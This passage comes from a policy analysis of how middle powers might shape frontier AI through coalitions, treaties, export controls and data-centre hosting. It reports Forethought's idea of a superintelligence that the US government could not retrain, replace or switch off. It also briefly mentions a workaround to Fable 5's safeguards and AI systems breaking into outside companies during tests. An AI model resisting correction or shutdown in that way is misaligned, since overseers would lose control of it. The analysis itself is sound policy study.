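The first two premises are also in tension. Middle powers have the most to offer while the race is close. If the United States pulls ahead, the guarantee becomes more valuable to them, but the United States has less need for their help.

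To make the promise last, Forethought suggests that middle powers could host secure data centres, buy large stakes in AI companies, or keep some means of retaliating if the United States broke the deal. As a final safeguard, they could insist that superintelligence be built to refuse any order to crush other countries. This would work only if the US government could not retrain, replace or switch off the system, which would permanently give AI a great deal of power. Forethought concedes that this might seem insane to Americans. Outsiders would also struggle to verify the safeguard, because they would have to judge who would win a conflict between the AI and the people trying to override it.

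Some countries have already moved closer to the United States by choice. Chatham House cites the United Arab Emirates, the first international partner in the American data-centre project Stargate, and describes this as alignment from a position of strength. Few other middle powers can offer as much money and energy.

The plan could make a safety arrangement harder to reach. Members would help the leading American developers move faster, and China would have less reason to trust the members as inspectors or mediators. Forethought thinks that middle powers should demand a pause if the United States is heading for total dominance, but that Washington might refuse. It also warns that alerting governments to the value of superintelligence could hasten its development.

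### Pooling assets to preserve choice

A less dramatic plan is for middle powers to share what they have so that neither great power can dictate to them. Brookings calls this "modular sovereignty". Its premises are:

1. No middle power can match the United States or China alone, but together they have enough capital, technology, industrial data and customers to avoid complete dependence.
2. They don't need the best models. They can compete where buyers care who runs a system and under whose laws, as in hospitals, power grids, ports and defence.
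3. They can share what needs scale, such as computing power and testing, while each country keeps control over how it uses AI.
4. Governments will promise to buy the results.
5. The United States will tolerate the effort, or the coalition will be strong enough to withstand its displeasure.

Officials and researchers find the idea of such a coalition attractive. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) argues for small groups of trusted partners with complementary strengths. The British government had already announced in April that it would work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security. But the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said this should not be seen as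 weakening Britain's "deep, close and enduring relationship" with the United States, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

Taxpayers would pay most of the cost. Brookings estimates that a credible effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years. In July 2026 the European Commission offered up to €10 billion in public money for large AI computing centres, hoping to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. The combined €30 billion (about $35 billion) is around 5 per cent of the $700 billion that five American companies may spend in 2026.

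Government purchasing could help close the gap. Public authorities in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so committing 1 per cent of that to the coalition's products would create €20 billion of yearly demand. Companies could borrow against these contracts, as Airbus could against early orders for its aircraft. If the products were worse or more expensive than American ones, hospitals and utilities would bear a hidden cost.

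The hardest part is getting governments to give up control of the money. Airbus succeeded because one company had a budget, customers and responsibility for delivering aircraft. Gaia-X, a European attempt to build a shared cloud and data system, had a standards association and little capital, and never produced a rival to the American cloud companies. Brookings proposes letting a large majority of members approve major spending, so that no single country could block it, but countries that still compete over where to put a data centre may not accept that. Pooling also preserves only limited choice. Japan's Noetra project, which would be a natural starting point, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips that remain subject to American rules.

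Pooling resources would do little by itself to restrain frontier developers, and Brookings advises against using the supply chain to apply pressure. Pooling might still help a safety arrangement indirectly, because a government with an alternative supplier can more easily refuse an American demand.

### Preparing for deployment instead

Leicht thinks that AI safety advocates have given middle powers the wrong job. He would have them stop seeking leverage over American and Chinese development and concentrate on how AI affects their own people. His reasoning runs:

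1. No US government will let other countries decide how Americans develop AI.
2. Foreign rules influence American companies most when few politicians are paying attention, and AI is now far too prominent for that.
3. Failed attempts do harm. They lead Americans to associate AI safety with foreign regulation, and lead people in middle powers to associate it with sacrificing the national interest.
4. Middle powers face serious harms from AI and can do a lot to reduce them.
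5. They have limited money, expertise and political credibility, so whatever they spend on leverage is unavailable for that work.

His two main examples of the harms are that criminals may use AI against rich countries whose governments have been slow to prepare, and that AI may replace local workers while the profits go to American companies. In the second case, a middle power may have too little left to tax and redistribute, whereas the US government can tax the companies. Leicht also sees an advantage in middle powers' weakness. A US government worried about misuse might try to regulate the models, but a European government that can't would have to fund defences, which could also benefit other countries.

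RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* similarly urges Britain and Canada to pool their resources and put AI to practical use. Such work carries little risk of retaliation, and each government pays mainly for things its own citizens want.

The fourth premise covers only some of the dangers. Better cyber defences can stop many criminals, but they would do little if an American company lost control of a superintelligent system. Someone who thinks that possible might prefer a 1 per cent chance of influencing frontier development to a good chance of preventing fraud. Leicht's answer is the third premise. If failed attempts to influence frontier development make Washington less willing to accept any limits, such an attempt could increase the danger it was meant to reduce. But his evidence for that harm is mostly his reading of American politics, and those politics could change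 after a serious accident.

He leaves open the possibility that middle powers could influence AI development later, from a stronger economic position. He also expects some might try to halt it if their situation became desperate enough, even though using their position in the chip supply chain to do so would be "economically suicidal".

The dispute remains unsettled among funders. Leicht advises the Astralis Foundation's funding call, but so do Yoshua Bengio and Robert Trager. The call invites proposals for building leverage, using it to make AI safer, and helping the great powers coordinate. Most grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million. Applications closed on 23 October 2026, and the foundation expected to make final decisions within eight weeks.

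### The June 2026 export controls

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could cut off its allies' access to American AI models. Anthropic had just given governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries access to Mythos, its most capable model, and had released Fable 5, a more limited version, to the public that week. On 12 June the government ordered the company to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To ensure it complied, Anthropic shut down both models for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

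The government cited national security but gave no details in its letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said the demonstration it reviewed had revealed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, but the government published no evidence at the time that it was more serious.

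Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that the Commerce Department dropped the restrictions on 30 June. In exchange, Anthropic promised to find and reduce security risks, to tell the US government about malicious activity, and to help with standards for later models. Winter-Levy writes that Washington also barred OpenAI for a time from releasing GPT-5.6 publicly.

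The episode shows that the US government will restrict a frontier model when it sees a danger, but on its own terms and starting with foreigners. It also casts doubt on Forethought's suggestion that hosting data centres would secure access. The order restricted access by nationality, so a British user would have lost Fable 5 even if the model had run on servers in Britain.

### Reactions at the G7

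G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days after the order. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset". Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be at fault if they simply accepted the situation and didn't diversify (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). President Macron called the American decision "strictly nationalist", though he welcomed the recognition that frontier models could be dangerous.

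The middle powers were all annoyed, but much of what they wanted was access to advanced AI. Newsday (2026) reports that Macron pleaded with the United States not to keep advanced AI to itself, while promising more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that he also explored supplying the models through "trusted partners". The European Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, challenged anyone to find a more trusted partner than Europe. He was arguing for an exemption for Europe, which would have done nothing for Brazil or Kenya.

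OpenAI's Sam Altman called for an international forum to set testing standards. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind reportedly favoured a US-led coalition, and Amodei wanted chip restrictions that would exclude China. Capacity's *Tech titans caution G7* (2026) notes that the summit produced no framework for deciding who would control or have access to computing power.

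European governments did not break with Washington. The EU was preparing to join Pax Silica when the order arrived, and the Netherlands signed up the same month. Bertuzzi (2026) found in *AI takes centre stage at G7* that European governments were "far from united" on how far to go, or how much to spend, to reduce their dependence.

### Tariffs and security guarantees

Carney has done more than most leaders to promote joint action. In January 2026 he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the international order had suffered "a rupture, not a transition" and called on middle powers to coordinate against economic coercion (University of Bath, *The UK and Canada*). By September he was touring Europe, apparently looking for what *As Trump’s America goes it alone on AI* (McElroy, 2026) calls a workaround.

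Canada is also one of the countries that Washington can hurt most easily. Gillies and Ma report that more than 70 per cent of its exports go to the United States, and that its trade agreement with the United States and Mexico was up for renewal when Carney criticised the June order. Carney wants to double exports to other countries within ten years. If he succeeds and sales to the United States stay level, the United States will still buy about 54 per cent of Canada's exports.

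The United States has several ways to discourage a coalition. Brookings expects that Washington could attach conditions to licences for advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, or use Section 232, a law that lets the president impose tariffs on national security grounds. It could also link AI to defence. The countries that hold the main foreign chokepoints in chip production would be especially exposed to this, because they depend heavily on American protection.

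American companies need these countries' machines, materials and memory chips, so severe pressure would also hurt the United States. That should discourage an all-out trade war, but Washington can still divide a coalition by offering model access or a lower tariff to one government at a time. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger together than apart. That may well be true of the group, but a member with a good enough private offer might still do better by accepting it.

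Temporary cut-offs like the one in June probably strengthen a coalition that wants alternatives to American AI and weaken one that wants to restrain the United States. Losing access for 18 days gave governments a reason to spend money on their own AI, but it also reminded them how much more they could lose. Twenty countries did launch the Call for Control three months later, but by then AI systems had broken into outside companies during tests, so the export controls don't fully explain the launch. A permanent cut-off might have a different effect, since governments that had already lost access would have less to fear from retaliating.

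### Who pays inside the coalition

Even without American pressure, members would disagree about who should bear the losses. In an invented example, ten countries are considering a joint supply cut to make both great powers accept limits on AI, and success would be worth 10 points to each country. Two of them supply chips or chip-making machines and would lose 30 points each, while the other eight would lose 2 each. The coalition as a whole would gain, because the benefits total 100 points and the losses 76. But each supplier would end up 20 points worse off, so both would refuse.

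The other eight could solve this by paying 5 points each, which would give each supplier 20:

| | Benefit | Cost | Result without compensation | Result with compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 2 suppliers | 10 | 30 | −20 | 0 |
| Each of 8 other members | 10 | 2 | +8 | +3 |

This bargain is fragile. If three of the eight members declined to contribute, the other five would have to contribute 8 points each, their entire gain. A fourth refusal would make full compensation impossible, and each member would rather let the others contribute. The coalition's total gain is only 24 points, so if the plan needs both suppliers, the United States could defeat it by offering one of them anything worth more than that. And if the supply cut had only an even chance of working, the expected benefit would fall to 50, less than the cost.

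At ASML's recent rate of profit, compensating the company for one year could cost €20 billion, twice the public money on offer for Europe's new AI computing centres. Its workers, its own suppliers and the chipmakers waiting for its machines would also want compensation. None of the four strategies includes a fund of that size for suppliers such as ASML.

A coalition can get countries to contribute more easily when it can exclude those that don't. Under the plan from Brookings, countries would receive access to shared computing and technology in return for money, energy, data or purchasing commitments, so a country that contributed nothing could be refused access. A pact to prevent superintelligence cannot withhold its main benefit in this way, because if it succeeded, a country that contributed nothing would be just as safe as the others. The pact does reserve one benefit for members, continued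 trade in AI hardware and software with one another. But this is worth most to countries that buy chips, while the countries that make them would still lose their largest market.

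## Why a country may gain by staying out or cheating

Environmental treaties also benefit countries that contribute nothing to them, and the economist Scott Barrett has long studied why a few of them succeed anyway. No world government exists to make states join a treaty or comply with it, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett (2013) counts a treaty as self-enforcing if no member would do better by leaving, no outsider would do better by joining or by acting differently, and the members would not want to change what it requires of them.

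*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) found that self-enforcing treaties achieve little when many countries share a resource.

### Why large coalitions lose members

In *On International Cooperation*, Harstad (2024) uses a simple model of a climate treaty to explain the problem. The treaty's members choose the cuts that are best for the group. Suppose each unit of pollution that one country cuts is worth 1 to every other country. Each further unit is harder to cut, so a country that cuts *n* units more than it would for its own sake loses n²/2.

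In a coalition of three, each member cuts 2 extra units, one for each partner that benefits, at a cost of 2. A member that leaves saves this 2. But the two remaining members each have one fewer partner to consider, so each cuts one unit less. The leaver therefore loses 2 and gains nothing overall. In a coalition of ten, each member cuts 9 extra units at a cost of 40.5. A member that leaves saves 40.5 and loses only 9, because the other nine each cut one unit less. With these assumptions, no coalition of more than three countries is stable.

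Real treaties are often much larger. Nearly every country has joined the Paris Agreement on climate change, for example. One of Harstad's explanations is that modest treaties attract more members, just as the Call for Control attracted more than the firmer Paris Call. Another is that when a country leaves, the remaining members can sign only a short-term agreement and invest less until it returns, so the delay hurts the leaver too. Members of an AI agreement could likewise renew it a year at a time until an important holdout joined. But they would be threatening to start racing again, which would endanger them as much as the holdout.

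### Total effort and the weakest link

How much a single holdout matters depends on the kind of safety the agreement is meant to provide. Barrett's chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) separates problems by whose effort counts. Limiting climate change depends on the total effort, so a small holdout does little damage. Eradicating a disease depends on the weakest link, because one country that fails can reinfect the rest. Developing a vaccine depends on the best single effort. For example, American researchers developed the polio vaccines, and the whole world used them.

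AI safety includes all three. If most countries protect their networks against AI-assisted hacking, there will be less of it even if a few do not. A reliable way to make models do what their developers intend would be like a vaccine. Preventing an uncontrollable superintelligence depends on the least careful developer able to build one. Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council in September that no country could contain such a danger alone, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

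Most countries are not "able to build one", including any holdout with almost no chips. *Book Review* (Anomaly, 2009), which discusses Barrett's *Why Cooperate?*, similarly notes that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little greenhouse gas to affect the climate much.

The last country to eliminate smallpox had a strong reason to finish, since everyone could then stop vaccinating. International donors spent about $100 million on eradication, which saved the world some $1.35 billion a year. AI developers have the opposite incentive, because the more of them stop, the more the last one can earn from customers who have no other supplier. The comparison with disease is therefore too optimistic about the final few countries. Recruiting them could be the hardest part, unless members refuse to buy from them.

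Fear of a catastrophe can make countries keep to a treaty if everyone knows what would trigger the catastrophe. Barrett discusses an experiment in which groups of six students received €40 each and could pay into a common pot. If a group paid in €120, its members kept what they had left. If it paid in less, each member had a 90 per cent chance of losing everything. The students could not talk to each other, and half the groups failed to reach €120.

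Barrett calculates that a treaty would have saved all six. If each promised €20, each would keep €20. If one pulled out, the other five would do best to pay a total of €84, leaving the sixth to pay the last €36 and keep only €4, so nobody would want to leave. But when nobody knows exactly how much is enough, each payment lowers the risk only a little, and countries usually go back to relying on one another's payments.

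AI is much closer to the uncertain case. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty mentioned earlier, acknowledges that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities. A government can always argue, probably correctly, that one more training run on its territory is unlikely to cause harm.

### A condition for staying out

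A government can compare what it would earn from work that an agreement forbids with what it would risk. It gains by staying out if

G > (p × L) + (q × F)

Here G is the gain, p is the rise in the chance of a catastrophe, L is that country's own loss from the catastrophe, q is the chance that others detect the work, and F is the penalty if they do.

In an invented example, a country could gain $10 billion by letting foreign companies train forbidden models in its data centres, and the penalty for doing so is $15 billion. The training would raise the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The catastrophe would cost the country $2 trillion, so its own share of the added risk is 0.001 × $2 trillion, or $2 billion.

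If detection is 40 per cent likely, the expected penalty is 40 per cent of $15 billion, or $6 billion. Adding the $2 billion gives $8 billion, which is less than the $10 billion gain, so the country stays out. If detection is 60 per cent likely, the expected penalty is $9 billion and the total is $11 billion, so the country joins. The break-even probability of detection is (10 − 2)/15, or about 53 per cent.

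The country counts only its own losses. If the same catastrophe would cost the world $100 trillion, the added risk costs the world $100 billion, fifty times what the country counts.

The country's view of the danger matters as much as the penalty. If it put the added risk at 0.6 percentage points, its own expected loss would be $12 billion and it would join without any threat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for two superpowers that can either pause or race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if they race. Once each thinks losing control would be bad enough compared with the prize for winning, pausing serves its own interests. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that even a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning could gain from a treaty, and that the state behind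 could offer it concessions if it hesitated.

Roussel and colleagues also describe a case they call Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. No middle power is close enough to do this today, but a long pause would give one of them time to get close. According to the draft treaty, if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

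The example optimistically assumes that detection always leads to punishment. Barrett argues that a threat works only if it is severe and the countries making it would be better off carrying it out. Severe punishments also hurt the countries that impose them, and as more countries join an agreement, restricting it to punish one member harms the rest more. When the United States refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, the other members went ahead without it. If detection is 80 per cent likely but members punish only 60 per cent of the breaches they find, the chance of being punished is 48 per cent, and the country in the example stays out.

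Guaranteeing members access to AI can make up for weak enforcement. Suppose members receive computing time and models worth $3 billion that outsiders cannot get. A country that stays out is certain to forgo these benefits, so the break-even point falls to (10 − 2 − 3)/15, or 33 per cent. A member that cheats loses access only if others catch it, so the offer of access deters cheating less than it deters staying out.

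| Value of access for members | Detection needed to make a holdout join | Detection needed to stop a member cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 53% |
| $3 billion | 33% | 44% |
| $6 billion | 13% | 38% |
| $8 billion | 0% | 35% |

If access were worth $8 billion, the country would sign even without the threat of a penalty. It would still cheat if it thought the chance of detection was below 35 per cent.

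Under the Montreal Protocol, rich members paid developing countries the extra cost of giving up ozone-destroying chemicals, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. It became one of the most successful environmental treaties. Anomaly adds that these chemicals had cheap and effective substitutes, whereas fossil fuels did not. A country asked to give up frontier AI could keep using today's models, which would be a good substitute at first but a worse one each year as the benefits of newer models grew.

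### Demands for access at the United Nations

Many governments asked for something like this reward at the UN in September 2026. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects their statements. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council on 23 September that his government took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI. But he said that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", meaning that a few countries or companies should not end up controlling who gets the technology. Dar also backed a China-led initiative for AI cooperation, according to *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (Geo News, 2026).

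Others wanted different things:

- *Technology.* Bangladesh asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. The Democratic Republic of the Congo backed a fund to help poorer countries build AI capacity, and pointed out that AI infrastructure needs minerals such as its cobalt.
- *A say in the rules.* Barbados said every state should be able to shape them, and South Africa wanted an African role. Turkey called for a UN convention.
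- *Freedom to build.* India defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" with its own models. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, said "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia."
- *No early regulation.* Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate pre-emptively and offered AI companies tax incentives and limited liability.

An agreement could meet Bangladesh's request with money and computing time. It could meet Barbados's only by sharing power over the rules, and India's might conflict with any cap on training. Still, a country that asks for access or influence may also accept limits. South Africa and Turkey had both signed the Call for Control. The countries also made these requests in public speeches, where governments have every reason to ask for more than they would settle for.

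Existing proposals would use access as both reward and punishment. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews plans to share AI resources with countries behind the frontier, and a proposed international organisation that would certify whether states met its standards. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states to keep their certificates. If the United States and China adopted such a scheme, most countries would find it very hard to stay out, which is much like what Dar was warning about.

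### The nuclear bargain and two refusals

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the best-known exchange of restraint for technology. It recognised a right to peaceful nuclear energy for countries that gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections, and it committed members to sharing equipment and knowledge. The IAEA still provides this help, and Wasil and colleagues note that the chemical weapons inspectorate offers similar support for peaceful chemistry.

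Sharing nuclear technology had a serious drawback, because equipment supplied for peaceful use can also help make weapons. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. AI may be easier to share safely. A country needs a reactor to run a nuclear power station, but it can use AI chips in a supervised data centre abroad without possessing them.

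India never joined the NPT, which it considered unfair because it let five countries keep their weapons. It objected to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty for much the same reason, although it had called for an end to testing as early as 1954. During the negotiations in Geneva, it asked the nuclear powers to commit to disarming by a fixed date. They refused, and in August 1996 India blocked the text. Australia then took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty can take effect only after 44 named countries, including India, have ratified it. India tested more weapons in 1998 and has still not signed.

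India eventually benefited from staying out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In 2008 the United States persuaded the countries that export nuclear technology to exempt India from their rule against supplying states outside the treaty's inspection system. India got much of the access to nuclear technology that the NPT offers its members while keeping its nuclear weapons.

In May 2009 the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva agreed to start talks on banning the production of plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons. The conference works by consensus, so Pakistan has been able to block the talks for more than fifteen years. Pakistan argues that a ban on new production would preserve India's larger stocks, and that the 2008 exemption made this worse by letting India import fuel for its power stations and save its own uranium for bombs.

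India and Pakistan would see a freeze on frontier AI as similar to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries that had already trained powerful models would keep them, and the others would promise not to catch up. Governments that remember the treaty talks are likely to ask what the countries ahead in AI would give up.

### Limited, greedy and total spoilers

India and Pakistan had reasons for refusing that others could at least have tried to address. Stedman's typology of spoilers, which he first published in 1997, matches the response to the reason. Stedman distinguishes three types by their goals:

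- A *limited* spoiler wants something specific, such as security or recognition, though it may refuse to compromise on it. Others can win it over by meeting that demand.
- A *greedy* spoiler asks for more when asking is cheap and less when it is risky. Concessions alone encourage it, so others need clear rules of conduct, with rewards for keeping them and punishments for breaking them.
- A *total* spoiler wants complete power and will not change its aims. Others have to defeat it or leave it too weak to do much harm.

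The types were devised to describe civil wars and fit governments only loosely. India resembles a limited spoiler. It wanted recognition as a nuclear power, received something close to that in 2008, and has not tested a nuclear weapon since. A greedy spoiler would be a country that demanded chips in return for signing an AI agreement, then cheaper chips, then an exemption for its largest data centre. A total spoiler would be a government determined to build superintelligence first and use it to dominate everyone else. No middle power currently has the means to attempt this.

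Milei is harder to classify. Access to foreign models would not address his objection to government control, but his offer of tax breaks suggests that he also wants investment, and a large enough penalty could outweigh what he gains from it. Stedman adds that a new leader can remove a problem that comes from the old leader rather than from his followers.

The types are easy to confuse at first because a greedy government will describe its demands as limited. Stedman found that peacemakers often offered concessions out of convenience, without working out which type they faced. Negotiators could guard against this by tying each concession to an inspection, since a government that wants AI for its hospitals has little reason to object to inspectors monitoring the chips.

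Dealing with one spoiler can also create trouble with another. In Rwanda in the early 1990s, the UN threatened to withdraw its peacekeepers unless the president carried out a peace agreement. This put pressure on him but encouraged extremists who wanted the peacekeepers gone. The nuclear exemption for India had a similar but milder effect on Pakistan. If the members of an AI agreement gave one holdout special terms, they could expect its rivals to ask for the same.

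Another of Stedman's strategies, the "departing train", is to go ahead on a fixed date whether or not the spoiler takes part, as the UN did with Cambodia's election in 1993. The NPT worked this way, since it needed only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other countries to take effect. The test ban instead gave each of its 44 named countries a veto over its taking effect.

### MIRI's plan for holdouts

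The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wrote the draft treaty on superintelligence, argues that the treaty could work without every country joining. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer. The halt might last for decades, though people could keep using existing AI systems.

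The treaty would restrict some middle powers more than others. Epoch AI estimates that training Mistral Large 2 took about 21 times as much computing as the treaty would allow, so France would have to stop its leading developer, Mistral, from training new models of that size. Kenya would give up almost nothing it has now.

MIRI's case for managing without some countries starts with chips. If the United States, China and their close allies joined, outsiders could hardly make advanced AI chips or buy them, and the ones they already had would wear out or become obsolete. Members would move their own chips into monitored data centres, so outsiders could not secretly rent them either. In terms of the condition above, this reduces the gain from staying out. Other parts of the plan affect the remaining terms:

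- *Access.* Countries that join could use the members' supervised data centres for approved purposes. Richer members would help poorer ones with technical advice and the cost of monitoring.
- *Detection.* Members would share intelligence, protect whistleblowers and carry out inspections at 24 hours' notice.
- *Penalties.* Members would ban AI services from countries outside the agreement and could impose sanctions. If any state moved towards superintelligence, they could go on to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling its hardware.

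Under the treaty, members would also forbid their citizens to fund, teach or carry out banned research, even abroad, and would pay for former AI developers to move into safer work. A state that wanted to leave would have to spend 12 months helping to dismantle its largest AI facilities. The NPT, whose withdrawal clause North Korea used, requires only three months' notice.

MIRI acknowledges that even harmless holdouts would burden members, who would have to keep watching them and would worry that other members were secretly moving research there. Companies not bound by the rules could undercut those that followed them, and the companies that lost business would lobby their own governments to stay out. The cost of monitoring would be hardest on small countries in the early years, when few members shared it, which is why MIRI wants the largest economies to join first.

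### Objections to the plan

MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how to deal with countries that pursue dangerous technology. These examples are worrying because North Korea built nuclear weapons despite some of the heaviest sanctions in the world. The world has lived with that failure, but MIRI believes it could not survive even one superintelligence. MIRI can reply that sanctions did not deprive North Korea of uranium, which it mines itself, whereas hardly any country could replace the AI chip supply chain, but then the plan depends on the chip controls working.

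The harshest penalties are least credible against the holdouts that matter most. India has nuclear weapons, a vast market and many skilled programmers. Members might cut off its chip supply, but India's government would know that they are unlikely to bomb a data centre near Hyderabad.

Cheating also gets easier the longer a halt lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that if computing power keeps growing during a pause, a secret project needs less time to reach the level where development stopped. At the growth rate used earlier, capacity multiplies by 6.25 in two years, so a training run that would have occupied a country's chips for 100 days would take 16. Inspectors who visit once a quarter could easily miss it. MIRI's treaty would track new chips but would not stop factories from making them. Cutting production would slow the growth in computing power, but it would also make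 chips scarcer for hospitals and businesses.

MIRI thinks a poorly equipped country would need many years to make up for the members' advantage in chips by improving its algorithms. Under MIRI's proposed treaty, a technical body could lower the training thresholds immediately if it saw a danger, and the change would last 30 days unless the governing council objected. That may be necessary for safety, but a country that joined would be accepting limits that could tighten without its agreement.

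A council that starts with only the United States and China could be accused of gatekeeping. The treaty is fairer than the NPT in one important way, since both countries would have to stop training frontier models themselves. But they would still run the system, and MIRI would add other states only as it seemed useful. Countries such as Barbados and South Africa asked for a larger role than that.

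A promise of access is also worth less if the countries making it can withdraw it. After Washington cut off its closest allies from Anthropic's models in June, a cautious government might put the chance that members would honour the promise at 50 per cent. In the earlier example, access worth $3 billion would then count as $1.5 billion, and the detection rate needed to make the country join would rise from 33 to 43 per cent. If the country hosted one of the supervised data centres, members would find it harder to withdraw the computing time, though not the models. But the country could also seize the chips if it decided to leave.

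## Data centres, chip diversion and national AI projects outside an agreement

No agreement yet limits frontier AI training, but any that did would have to address what several middle powers are already doing. The Gulf states and Malaysia host large data centres. American officials suspect companies in Singapore and Malaysia of passing restricted chips to China. Some European governments want a frontier developer of their own.

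### Hosts in the Gulf and Malaysia

The United Arab Emirates is building a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts (GW). It would be the largest of its kind outside the United States, according to *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026). The American and Emirati presidents unveiled it in May 2025 under a new technology agreement between their governments (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). The first stage, Stargate UAE, will cost $30 billion and supply 1 GW. Two buildings with 0.2 GW of capacity were complete by early December 2026, according to *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026).

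G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser, controls G42. OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia are among the American partners. To get American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States.

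In November 2025 Washington authorised exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to both G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. In July 2026 it let the Emirati government and approved companies, including G42 and Amazon, receive AI chips without a licence. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) lists the official reasons, which include Emirati help against Iran and more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States but nothing about AI safety.

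Saudi Arabia is at an earlier stage. Humain has announced a 500 MW data centre with Elon Musk's xAI and said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, but it has firmly arranged much less. In October 2026 it added plans for 84 MW, including 50 MW for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). In November it signed two loans worth up to $667 million. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), one loan pays for about 25 MW of chips and the other for grid connections that could serve 1 GW.

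Malaysia's data centre growth has come mostly from private companies, many of them in Johor, the state next to Singapore. The country has 117 data centres with a combined maximum power demand of about 23.5 GW, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). Much of that must still be unbuilt, because people in the industry put present capacity at 1.4 GW. They think about half of present capacity serves the Chinese market, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). Malaysia does not require data centres to disclose who uses them, but Nvidia asks its cloud partners for some information about customers and caps their Chinese business at 49 per cent.

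| Project | Capacity so far | Capacity planned | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus | 200 MW in finished buildings | 5,000 MW | 4% |
| Humain's November loans | chips for about 25 MW | grid connections for 1,000 MW | 2.5% |
| Malaysian data centres | about 1,400 MW | about 23,500 MW | 6% |

*The three rows measure slightly different things, so the shares are rough.*

All three hosts still need chips for more than nine-tenths of their planned capacity. A host that let a company carry out forbidden training would risk those deliveries for the sake of the few data centres it has now. This gives the United States and the other chip suppliers strong leverage over hosts, but that leverage will weaken as hosts install more chips, because a country with 5 GW of working chips could do without new ones for several years.

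The host countries already have significant computing capacity. 200 MW would run about 200,000 H100s at the power consumption Koopmanschap and Barten give, and newer chips do more with the same power. Once filled with chips, the two finished buildings in Abu Dhabi could reach California's threshold in about two weeks.

The UAE has promised to keep its distance from China, and its largest partners are American, so the company most likely to use Abu Dhabi for a forbidden training run would be American. The US government could use its control over the chips to stop this, but only if it wanted to. An agreement should therefore apply to companies wherever they train, as well as to training within particular territories. A cap that covered only American and Chinese soil would send business to the Gulf. Even without a cap, uncertainty over American policy could be an advantage for the region's technology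 companies, according to *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (Essaid, 2026).

### The Emirates as host and signatory

The UAE signed the Call for Control in September 2026 while building one of the world's largest AI campuses. The campus does not formally conflict with the Call, which sets no limit on computing power.

The UAE could show that it was serious when it signed the Call by making the Call's demands a condition of using the campus. A company that trained a model there would have to report serious incidents to the government and let outside evaluators test the model. Schwab and colleagues found no such duty in Emirati national law in July. The UAE could impose these conditions without the agreement of other signatories, and it would lose little, since most of its likely customers already promise something similar.

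A future cap on training would be a harder test of Emirati compliance. The government could cut the power to a data centre within minutes if it wanted to, but the security adviser who would probably have a say in that decision also controls the company that would lose the income.

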